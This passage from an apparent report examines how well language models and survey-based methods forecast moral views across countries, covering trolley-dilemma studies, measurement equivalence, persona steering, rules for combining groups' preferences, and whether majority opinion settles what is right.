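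*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, who had judged three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a man diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Loop is the same, except that the one worker's body stops the diverted trolley from reaching the five. In Footbridge, the man can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. The site offered the dilemmas in ten languages, and the analysis covers countries where at least 200 people answered all three.

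On average across countries, 81% of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The three dilemmas ranked in this order in all 42 countries. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular country could therefore predict these averages for every country, get the order right each time and achieve a high correlation across the dilemmas.

The level of willingness to sacrifice one person is harder to predict. Among countries with large samples, the difference between Switch and Loop was similar, but the difference between Loop and Footbridge varied widely. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than Chinese or Japanese respondents. However, willingness in the United States is among the highest in the West, and willingness in China and Japan is among the lowest in the East, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between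 East and West.

Awad and colleagues suggest that relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships, explains some of the variation. Endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, and this may do them more harm where people can't easily replace lost friends. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated at 0.67 with endorsing the sacrifice in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. Among Asian countries the correlations were 0.95 and 0.93, but the reported p-values imply that only six countries were included, so these correlations are too uncertain for a forecaster to rely on heavily.

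Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated earlier American experiments on whether people judge a sacrifice differently when the agent intends the victim's death or uses physical force. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, they found more support for sacrifice in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma in all 45 countries they studied. The effect of personal force appeared in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the original experiments, force and intention also had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. Bago and colleagues found this again in the West, but their evidence from the East and South was inconclusive. They found no strong association between a country's individualism and its answers, so a forecaster can't predict the answers from individualism alone.

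Awad and colleagues argue that the universal order probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. Forecasters can use the order whichever explanation is right, but the sample is a problem for predicting the levels, because the researchers estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

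### Measurement equivalence

Two countries' answers may also differ because the question doesn't measure the same thing in both, which means it lacks measurement equivalence. Suppose a translator renders "acceptable" with a word closer to "admirable". Fewer people who read the translation will then agree that it is acceptable to refuse to pay a brother's fees, even if they judge the refusal the same way as people in the other country.

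A simple model of an answer on a rating scale shows how this can go wrong:

answer = a + b × attitude + noise

Here a is the answer's starting level and b is how much it changes with the attitude being measured. Suppose people in two countries have the same average attitude, 5, and b is 0.8 in both. If a is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, the average answers will be 5 and 6, so the countries appear to differ by a point even though their average attitudes are the same. This can happen because of a translation, or because people in one country are more inclined to agree with any survey statement.

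When b differs between countries, it distorts comparisons of the gaps between groups within each country. If old and young people's attitudes are 2 points apart in both countries, their answers will be 1.6 points apart where b is 0.8, but only 0.8 apart where b is 0.4. A forecaster would wrongly conclude that the generations agree more in the second country.

Researchers usually check equivalence by asking several questions about the same attitude and testing whether one set of values for a and b fits every country. If only b matches, they can compare how attitudes relate to age or religion across countries, but comparing average attitudes requires a to match as well. For a single question, which can't be checked this way, they can have a second person translate it back into the original language, or give both versions to bilingual people.

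When the check fails, a predicted gap may still match the next survey's results if that survey uses the same wording, but it isn't a good forecast of how the two populations' values differ. A model trained on the answers may also wrongly predict the same gap for a new question whose wording doesn't produce it.

The universal order of the trolley dilemmas is a safer finding than the differences in endorsement levels between countries. If a translation of "should" made people equally reluctant to endorse all three sacrifices, endorsement would drop but the order would stay the same.

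### The Moral Machine in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models' choices in the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas match those of people in each country. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each dilemma with the options in both orders. The dataset, MultiTP, has 98,440 items. They tested 19 models from 2024 or earlier on it, including GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

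For each model and language, they calculated how often the model spared the side that people tend to favour on six of the Moral Machine's features: species, number of lives, sex, age, fitness and social status. They compared these six shares with the human ones:

misalignment = √(sum over the six features of (model's share − human share)²)

The score ranges from 0, a perfect match, to √6, or about 2.45. For countries with several languages, the researchers averaged the scores, weighted by the number of speakers.

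Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical error of 24.5 percentage points per feature. A coin toss would probably do better than the other 16 models. People in the original experiment spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time, so a coin toss would be off by 24.5 points on age. If it were off by about as much on species and number of lives, and by less on the three features where people's preferences are weaker, it would score between 0.42 and 0.60.

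The main reason is that the models' answers were too one-sided. GPT-4o mini, which scored worst of the 19 models, spared humans over pets every time, which people don't do. Jin and colleagues also had the models give their most likely answer instead of sampling one, which exaggerates majorities, as it does in silicon samples. The scores are therefore good evidence that these models didn't reproduce the spread of human choices, but they are only weak evidence of what the models know about different cultures.

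The language of the prompt changed the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the languages fell into four clusters. The model gave more weight to animals' lives in one cluster, which included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. Another contained English, Finnish and Chinese, a grouping one would not expect from the human data.

Some of this variation may come from wording rather than culture, because translating a dilemma also rewords it. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five English-style paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 75.9% of cases. In the rest, rewording alone split the answers more evenly.

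Widely spoken languages had no clear advantage. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.38 in Chinese, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.59 in Catalan. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against "language inequality". But when most of the error comes from overly one-sided answers, the score may be too crude to reveal differences in what a model has learned from each language.

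Measurement equivalence is a problem here too. The human participants looked at pictures of a crash with descriptions in one of ten languages, while the models read machine-translated text in 107. People assessed the translations in 44 languages, but a correct translation can still differ in emphasis. The models also had to complete a sentence about whom the car "should save", so they gave their own recommendations rather than forecasts of what people in a country would choose.

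### Steering a model with a small panel

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to bring such answers closer to each country's without training the model further. Their method, DISCA, uses persona prompting but treats the personas as a small survey panel. It has four steps, explained here with an example (the figures for the dilemma are invented).

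1. **Personas.** World Values Survey data supply four descriptions per country: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and an average citizen. Each covers ten traits, such as religiosity, trust in strangers and national pride. The four can be nearly identical. The American ones differ only in national pride and in how strictly the person opposes contested acts.
2. **Anchor.** The model scores both options in a dilemma, and the gap between the scores shows how strongly it favours one of them. Suppose the gap in favour of saving the larger group is 1.5 without a persona and 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 with the four personas, whose average is 0.7. DISCA mixes the two figures. If the personas' average gets 65% of the weight, the anchor is 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 1.5, or 0.98.
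3. **Correction.** The program tries small random changes and favours those that bring the result closer to the personas, with a penalty for moving away from any of them. It does this twice. If the two runs disagree, as they more often do when the personas are far apart, it shrinks the correction. Corrections are usually tiny, so the result here stays at about 0.98.
4. **Running country estimate.** DISCA also keeps a running average of its results for the same country. This has no effect on the first 50 dilemmas, but its weight then grows to 93% by the last of 310. If the running average is 0.4, the final gap is 0.93 × 0.4 + 0.07 × 0.98, or 0.44.

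A logistic function turns the gap into a probability. In this example, the predicted chance of saving the larger group is 95% without a persona, 88% after the third step and 71% at the end. By then the forecast depends very little on the dilemma, and the running average mixes dilemmas about age, sex, species and everything else.

The case for moving less when personas disagree is statistical. If d is how far the model's answer really is from the population's, v is the variance among the personas and n is their number, the best fraction of the average correction to apply is

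d² / (d² + v/n)

With four personas and d equal to 1, this is 80% if v is 1 and 50% if v is 4. The formula assumes that the personas' errors are independent and cancel out on average, which is doubtful when one model produces all the personas. Because d isn't known in advance, DISCA uses the agreement between its two runs as a rough substitute.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on MultiTP dilemmas from 20 countries, in each country's own language. The seven models had 2 to 70 billion parameters, and none was close to the strongest models of late 2026. In the table, "softened" means the researchers left out the personas and divided the model's score gaps by 8, which makes every answer less extreme.

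| Model | Misalignment, unchanged | With DISCA | Softened only | Correlation with human pattern under DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.720 | −0.01 |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.454 | 0.346 | 0.381 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 0.426 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.638 | 0.571 | 0.520 | −0.35 |
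| Gemma 4 E2B (2B) | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.425 | 0.46 |

DISCA reduced misalignment by 10 to 24% on six models and by 3% on the smallest. For Phi-4, a single paragraph describing the country's values barely changed the score (0.452, compared with 0.454 for the unchanged model).

Even with DISCA, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-3.5-mini still had a negative correlation with the human pattern, meaning their stronger preferences tended to be on the wrong features. The main cause was that, in all 20 countries, both models saved the larger group less often than people do. When the researchers replaced Llama's figure for the number of lives with the human one, its correlation was no longer negative in any country.

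### Knowledge of the country or less extreme answers?

Softening uses no information about any country, yet it beat DISCA on four of the seven models. With a factor of 3 instead of 8, it also narrowly beat DISCA on Magistral (0.348 against 0.350). Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that choosing the factor this way requires the human answers, so softening wouldn't be a fair rival in practice. But much of the improvement can be achieved just by making a model's answers less confident.

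Another comparison used six personas per country, each with an ordinary demographic description and no survey statistics. Averaging their answers reduced Phi-4's misalignment from 0.454 to 0.364, about five sixths of DISCA's improvement. Averaging several answers also tends to make the result less extreme.

In the most direct test, the researchers gave DISCA the wrong country's survey profile. On Qwen2.5-7B, misalignment rose from 0.356 to 0.357 with a random country's profile and 0.359 with the most distant one. On Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 0.395 to 0.412 and 0.416, respectively. The correct profile gave a better result in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. The wrong profiles reduced the smaller model's improvement over a separate run of the unchanged model by at most 3%, and the larger model's by roughly a quarter. DISCA barely improved the larger model over another baseline, which the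 researchers recorded along with the personas' answers.

The researchers then compared each country's predictions with the human answers from a randomly chosen other country. The predictions were no closer to the right country's answers than to the random country's. So DISCA may have moved these models towards human choices in general without capturing differences between countries. Cao and colleagues similarly found that trained models kept most of their improvement when the prompt named the wrong country.

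The correction in the third step, which gives the method its name, also contributes little. Removing it slightly improved the average score of all seven models. Combining the personas' average with the running country estimate did at least as well as the full method on six of them. A comparison with the overall-average baseline, here the average human answer across all countries, would settle the question of cultural knowledge. Dao-Sy and colleagues excluded competing methods that use human answers because DISCA doesn't use them.

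Specific information about a society may be more useful than a general description of its values. NormAd tests whether a model can judge if behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country. Qwen2.5-7B was right 55.4% of the time when the prompt named only the country, and 57.6% when DISCA's personas were added. When the prompt also stated the relevant local rule, accuracy was 74.8% without DISCA and 70.8% with it. For the brother's fees, a forecaster might do better to find out what siblings in the country normally owe one another than to describe how religious or trusting its people are.

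### Estimating a nation's values directly

A more direct approach is to ask a model how people in a country would answer. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate for Western societies than for others, and their errors were especially large for the Middle East.

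*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that compared AI models' predictions with people's own moral judgments. People in different countries had rated statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ten times per question, how the average person in each country would respond, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. These models are old, and the strongest current ones may not make errors of the same size.

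The models still underestimated non-Western populations when prompted in the local language. The researchers tested this by collecting answers to translated questionnaires from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and putting the same questions to the models in those languages. A further test based on a different theory of morality, covering 63 countries, gave a similar result.

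Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping, which would mean that the model has learned something false about a country. Flattening could produce the same errors, but may mean only that the model has learned too little. Suppose people in one country rate purity at 3 and people in another rate it at 4. A model that estimates 3.5 for both will overestimate the first and underestimate the second. This would produce the observed pattern if people outside the West tend to give higher ratings. The two explanations call for different remedies, and comparing how much the estimates and the real ratings vary between countries would help to tell them apart.

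The human ratings also have limits. The respondents took part online, so they may be more educated and internationally connected than their compatriots, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. People in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently. A forecast would have to account for these habits to match the ratings perfectly, so an error may reflect a mistake about how people use the scale rather than about their moral views.

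### Changing the language of the question

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model's own judgements shift towards those of a population when it answers in that population's language. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the questions on whether various acts are justifiable from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, using the original wording in each language. They asked every question ten times and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the results by how many people had filled in the survey in each language.

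The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but this variation did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. Its answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. They differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey answers did, but about as much or slightly more between countries within each group.

The model's errors varied by subject. It condemned bribery, fare-dodging and similar acts almost completely in every language, more strictly than people do. On divorce, abortion and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the values typical of Western countries. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter than non-Western populations on these issues, but they call errors with the same sign more permissive on suicide and prostitution, so the direction of the error is unclear. On political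 violence, the model was generally more permissive than people, and its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

As in MultiTP, the model was giving its own judgement, not a forecast. Vicario and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to rely on translating a question to predict a population's views. The language affects the answer, but it doesn't reliably bring it closer to what that population thinks.

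### Country as a stand-in for culture

Even a perfect national forecast can be badly wrong for groups within the country. Suppose 60% of a majority and 20% of a minority think the sibling may refuse, and the minority makes up a tenth of the population. A national forecast of 56% would then be exactly right, and a test that scores only national figures would count it as perfect, but it is off by 4 points for the majority and 36 for the minority. This is a practical concern because Yao and colleagues found large differences within cultures.

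Some communities hardly appear in national data. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, who were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good. The study doesn't show how far they differ from other Indonesians. But Indonesia has over 270 million people, so an ordinary national sample would include few or none of them, and a viral website would probably reach none.

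Predictions for migrants can differ depending on whether they are based on language or country of residence. For a Turkish-speaking family in Germany, a model that uses German survey data might give one prediction and a model that answers in Turkish another. Both may be wrong, because people who emigrate may differ from those who stay, and their views may change after they move. Jin and colleagues weighted languages by their number of speakers, which gives a better national average but no separate estimate for the family. Language also doesn't distinguish between countries that share it. Their study used the same Google Translate version of each dilemma in Spanish for both Spain and Mexico.

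Regional differences are easier to handle if a survey records where people live, because multilevel regression with poststratification can then produce estimates for small regions. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest building their personas from regional or community surveys, and they warn against inferring an individual's values from nationality.

Forecasters have to use data from neighbouring countries when a country has no surveys. The recent World Values Survey data that DISCA relies on cover about 66 countries and territories. In a test on the Middle East and North Africa, half of the countries had no survey data, so the researchers used profiles pooled from nearby countries. DISCA did worse in that test than simpler methods, such as naming the country in the prompt. Using neighbours' data is also most likely to fail where a society is unlike its neighbours, and forecasters couldn't detect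 the failure without local answers.

A small local survey would often be more useful than a more elaborate prompt. DISCA's best score, 0.346 with Phi-4, corresponds to an error of about 14 percentage points per feature. A random sample of 100 residents would typically be off by about 5 points on a question that divides people evenly.

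## Turning several groups' predicted views into one decision

A forecast can predict a different answer for each group, but a hospital with one kidney has to choose one patient. Even if every forecast is accurate, someone has to choose a rule for combining the groups' views, and different rules favour different groups. The chosen rule determines the decision, which may not be morally right.

### Averaging everyone's weights

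Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a rule for self-driving cars, for use only when a car can't avoid a crash and no law specifies what it should do. Researchers fit a set of weights to each voter's choices, then average the weights of all the voters. In an emergency, the car scores the possible outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest-scoring one. Researchers average the weights in advance because a car can't run 1.3 million separate models in a split second.

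To test the average, they compared its choices with the results of a vote among the voters' individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten. With two outcomes, their voting rule is the same as majority vote. The test therefore shows that the average usually picks the majority's choice, but it doesn't measure how often other voters get the outcome they prefer.

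They also proved that all the common voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest average score. However, the proof applies those rules to votes generated from the averaged model, which has already merged the voters' disagreements, so it doesn't show that the rules would produce the same outcome from the original voters' votes.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) still uses averaging, after scaling each person's weights to the same length. This selects the outcome with the highest average score across the people consulted, which is a reasonable aim, but the result depends on the scaling. Suppose one person cares about a single feature and another cares equally about two. If the squares of each person's weights must add up to 1, the first person has a weight of 1 and the second has two weights of 0.71. If the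 weights themselves must add up to 1, the first person's weight is still 1 but the second person's fall to 0.5 each, which gives less influence to people who care about several things.

### How a minority wins less than its share

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects a minority. In an invented example, a mediation service has to use one set of weights for all disputes between relatives, and 70% of the public care only about the children's security while 30% care only about loyalty. Averaging gives security a weight of 0.7 and loyalty a weight of 0.3, so when the two values conflict, the minority gets the outcome it prefers only if the loyalty at stake is more than about 2.3 times as large as the security at stake.

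To calculate how often that happens, draw each group's weights as an arrow, with security on one axis and loyalty on the other. The two arrows are 90° apart. Feffer and colleagues assume that the options are symmetric, meaning that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The chance that two sets of weights favour the same option is then

agreement = 1 − angle between the arrows / 180°

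At 90°, the groups agree in half of all cases. The average arrow lies 23.2° from the majority's, because the tangent of that angle is 0.3/0.7. Whenever the average departs from the majority's choice, it sides with the minority, so

minority's share of disputes = angle from majority to average / angle between groups

This gives 23.2/90, or about 26%, for a group that makes up 30% of the population.

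| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority's share falls as disagreement grows because opposing weights cancel out, and it is lowest at 180°, where the minority's weights are the majority's with the signs reversed. Averaging then leaves 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's weights. Scaling all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the choice, so the decision is the one the majority would make alone.

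The method used to combine people's weights may matter little when those weights are similar. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared fitted weights from the Moral Machine, a kidney study and a food charity. The angle between two people's weights averaged 21°, 57° and 62°, respectively, and several ways of combining the weights gave almost identical results. But when the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, at least one person in the kidney data agreed with fewer than one in a thousand of the pairwise rankings produced by the plain average.

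### Which results depend on the assumptions

The 26% figure holds only if the options are symmetric. If real family disputes usually put three times as much loyalty as security at stake, the minority would win most of them.

It also requires the two groups to be equally united. Feffer and colleagues assume that everyone in a group has the same weights. They say the problems don't simply disappear when members differ, but such differences can change the size of the effect and even reverse it. Suppose the majority's members disagree so much that their average arrow is only 0.6 as long as one person's, while the minority's members all agree. The overall average is then 0.42 for security and 0.3 for loyalty. This lies 35.5° from the majority's average view, and the minority wins about 39% of the disputes between the two groups' average views.

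The result for groups with exactly opposite weights is more robust because it doesn't depend on what the options are. The average ranks the options in the same order as the majority's weights, so the minority loses every dispute.

### When people exaggerate

So far, everyone has reported their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always misreport its weights so that the average matches its true ones. In the 90° example, the majority reports 0.90 for security and −0.43 for loyalty, as though loyalty counted against an outcome. The average weight on loyalty is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 = 0, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't do better than report honestly, because its honest report already moves the average as far towards loyalty as possible.

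This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium where each side settles on a single report. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium of this kind exists if the groups are less than 154.6° apart, as they are in both the 90° and 150° examples. Beyond that angle, at least one side can always do better by changing its report.

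The 154.6° limit depends on the options being symmetric, and the majority wins completely only if its members all want the same thing. Each side also needs to know the other's weights and the size of both groups, although Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members wouldn't have to coordinate. These conditions are demanding, but averaging gives people an incentive to exaggerate in a much wider range of cases. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by using surveys that people answered for other reasons. This works less well once respondents learn that their answers will influence decisions.

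### Other rules for the same two groups

Other rules treat the 30% minority very differently, even when everyone is honest.

| Rule | Disputes the minority wins at 90° | At 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 26% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote in each case | 0% | 0% |
| Median of the weights | 0% | 0% |
| Angular mean | 30% | 30% |
| Randomly drawn decider | 30% on average | 30% on average |
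| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% |

**Majority vote** satisfies the most people in each case and is easy to explain. The minority loses every dispute here because the same 70% always vote together. In real populations, majorities shift from case to case, so people who lose one vote may win the next.

With three or more options, majorities can also form a circle, as they did with Ana, Ben and Caro. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the maximal lottery, which handles such circles by choosing at random among the competing options. It wouldn't help the minority here, because it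 always picks the option that beats every other by majority vote when there is one.

**The median** makes exaggeration less effective. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's reply at 3, 6 and 6. If the first person falsely reports 0, the average drops from 5 to 4, closer to what that person wants, but the median stays at 6. The same approach works for weights if the rule takes the median weight on each feature. But when 70% of people have identical weights, the median always matches theirs, whatever the other 30% prefer.

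**A randomly drawn decider** gives the minority its full share of decisions on average. The system picks one person at random and follows that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report affects the decision only when the person who gave it is chosen. But two identical cases can end differently, and each decision ignores everyone else's views. Feffer and colleagues cite objections that this leaves too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions. If the system draws one person for all future cases instead of drawing again for each case, a 30% minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none.

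**The angular mean** achieves the same proportions without a lottery. It averages directions instead of weights, choosing the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. With these two groups, it lies 30% of the way from the majority to the minority, at 27° or 45°.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the angular mean agrees with each group on a share of comparisons at least equal to the group's share of the population. This result holds in the long run and with symmetric options. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it counts comparisons on which the groups already agree. When the weights of a 30% minority are 90° from the majority's, even the plain average agrees with the minority in 63% of comparisons. At 150°, it agrees in 27%, less than the 30% that the angular mean guarantees. Baharav and colleagues also show that no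 fixed set of weights can always provide such proportionality within each batch of decisions. A rule that reduces a group's influence after a decision goes in its favor can do so, but the public then has no single set of weights to inspect.

**Protecting the worst-off group** means choosing the weights that give the least satisfied group as much agreement as possible. With two groups, these weights lie halfway between them, so each group wins half of their disputes, even if one group is only 1% of the population. Many people would consider this unfair to the other 99%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes earlier work that applied this aim to language models.

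Taking account of how strongly people feel requires more data from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per person, researchers can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, because each option wins half the time in both cases. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

**Presenting several views** suits a chatbot that gives advice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a few answers that together represent the voters and listing them in one reply. A user who asks about the brother's fees could read the arguments for paying and for refusing. This leaves the choice to the user, so it can't work for a car about to crash. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate systems for different groups, but a national government may need one system for everyone, and separate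 systems could conflict.

**Deliberation** can change the views that the other rules treat as fixed. In a discussion, the two groups might agree that the sibling should offer a loan, an option the survey did not include. Feffer and colleagues recommend debate alongside any formal rule, and Halpern and colleagues mention AI tools that help groups find common ground. Deliberation takes time and may not end in agreement. It also limits how useful forecasts are, because a model that accurately predicts people's current views may not predict their views after discussion.

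### When the forecast distorts the decision

Forecasts can misrepresent groups in different ways, but a particular danger is that demographic prompts and partial pooling can both pull forecasts towards the majority's views. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), models can mispredict minority annotators even when they capture the majority's preferences well.

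In another invented example, the model predicts the majority's view correctly but places the 30% minority 45° from the majority, when the true angle is 90°.

| Rule | Real disputes the minority wins with an accurate forecast | With the distorted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 26% | 15% |
| Angular mean | 30% | 15% |
| Randomly drawn decider, using predicted weights | 30% | 15% |
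| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 25% |

The angular mean now lies 13.5° from the majority, which is 30% of the predicted 45° but only 15% of the actual 90°. If an auditor checks the system against the same forecasts, the minority will appear to receive exactly its share. The auditor would need answers from real members of the minority to find the error.

Exaggerating the difference causes other problems. Suppose the model places the minority 135° from the majority, wrongly implying that its members want the children to be less secure. The angular mean then settles 45% of real disputes in the minority's favor. If the random draw picks a minority member, the system acts against both groups in half of the cases where they actually agree.

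Having less data from a group can also reduce its influence. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that when developers train a language model on pooled preferences, views that appear more often in the data have more influence. If the 30% minority supplied only 10% of the weights in a plain average, it would win 7% of disputes at 90°.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used four small open models to predict the views of demographic groups, then combined the predictions to estimate national opinion. Counting every group equally gave slightly better national estimates overall than weighting groups by size, because errors tended to be larger for groups that made up more of the population.

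That is a reason to check the errors for each group, but not to give every group equal weight. In the 90° example, equal weights would settle half of the disputes in the 30% minority's favor. A small gain in forecasting accuracy doesn't justify that, though someone might defend it as protection for a minority.

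## Whether the predicted majority view is the correct one

An advice service might forecast that 70% of a community would excuse the sibling who won't pay the brother's fees, and then tell its users that refusing is fine. Developers rarely spell out the argument that leads from the forecast to the advice, but it has to be something like this:

1. The model reports what most of the group would say.
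2. What they would say is their considered judgement.
3. What most of them judge to be right is right, or is good evidence of what is right, or has authority over the decision.
4. So the system should act on it.

Most of the problems are in the third step, which combines three separate claims about what a majority view is worth. The first two steps can also fail.

### From a forecast to a considered judgement

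A forecast can come close to the true share and still name the wrong majority. If a model's errors follow a bell curve and average 10 percentage points in size, it will pick the wrong side about a third of the time when a group splits 55 to 45, but only about 5% of the time when the split is 70 to 30. The models that Russo and colleagues tested made their largest errors on evenly divided cases, so the risk on close questions is probably higher than a third.

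The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), reserved the term "considered judgements" for judgements people make when they are likely to judge well. He excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

Many survey answers don't reflect people's considered views. Someone who clicks through 13 crash dilemmas on a website may not have thought hard about any of them. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study departed from their own usual answer about one time in eight on the choices about who should get a kidney that divided them. Most people in Bigman and Gray's study saved women when they had to choose between the sexes, but nearly all preferred equal treatment when that was an option. A model that predicted the forced choices exactly could still be wrong about the policy nearly everyone wanted.

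People may also have their facts wrong. If a group condemns the refusal because its members wrongly believe the state will pay for the children's education, their verdict doesn't show what they would think if they knew the truth. Researchers can get closer to considered judgements by surveying people who have heard the facts and the arguments. Such surveys are small because they are expensive, so they give a model little data to learn from.

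### Does a majority make an act right?

According to the simplest form of cultural relativism, an act is right in a society if most of its members approve of it. An accurate prediction of the majority view would then settle moral questions. This is a stronger claim than most relativists make, and it has odd consequences.

If majority approval made an act right, an abolitionist in a society where most people approve of slavery would be mistaken to call it wrong, and would become correct only once enough people agreed. Rachels adds that this view leaves no room for moral progress, because a society that abandons slavery has only swapped one standard for another. A relativist can reply that reformers appeal to ideals their society already holds, such as equality, and show that slavery violates them. Reformers often do this, but the reply makes slavery wrong because of what those ideals imply,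 however many people approve of it, so predicting the majority's opinion would not establish whether slavery is wrong.

People also belong to many groups. Suppose 55% of people over 60 call the refusal wrong, while 65% of university graduates call it acceptable (both figures invented). If the majority view in a person's group is correct, and the sibling is a 67-year-old graduate, the refusal is both wrong and acceptable. A relativist could say which group counts, but would need an argument for the choice, and a predictive model can't supply one. Choosing the nation has the same problem, since nations contain communities with very different values, and migrants may have ties to two nations.

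The simple view also implies that a majority can't be wrong. When the group that expected free education learns the truth and changes its verdict, its members will probably say that they misjudged the sibling. But on the simple view their first verdict was correct, and the refusal went from wrong to right when they changed their minds. More careful relativists avoid this by tying moral truth to a society's standards, which its members can misapply.

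### Majority opinion as evidence

A more modest claim is that many people are less likely to be mistaken than one. The French mathematician Condorcet gave this idea an exact form in 1785. Suppose a question has one correct answer out of two, an odd number n of people judge it independently, and each has the same chance p of being right. Then

P(majority is right) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

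where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right.

| Judges | Majority is right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows what happens if people are slightly worse than chance on some question, perhaps because of a common prejudice: a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. To know which column applies, a researcher would need to know the correct answers to some moral questions without relying on the majority. Researchers have no record of correct answers about family loans comparable to the weather records that forecasters use to check their predictions.

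Independence is also hard to satisfy. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right on four questions in five, but a shared prejudice lowers everyone's chance to 20% on the fifth. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, and if the judges were independent, a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. With the shared prejudice, the majority is nearly always right on the first four questions and nearly always wrong on the fifth, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more judges would not improve this.

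The loss is worse when one language model stands in for many respondents. If r is the correlation between any two judges' answers, n judges carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 judges are worth about nine, whose majority would be right 73% of the time. If the model gives every simulated person the same answer, 101 of them are worth one. Simulating more people gives a more precise reading of the model's own probabilities, but it adds no new opinions about the brother's fees.

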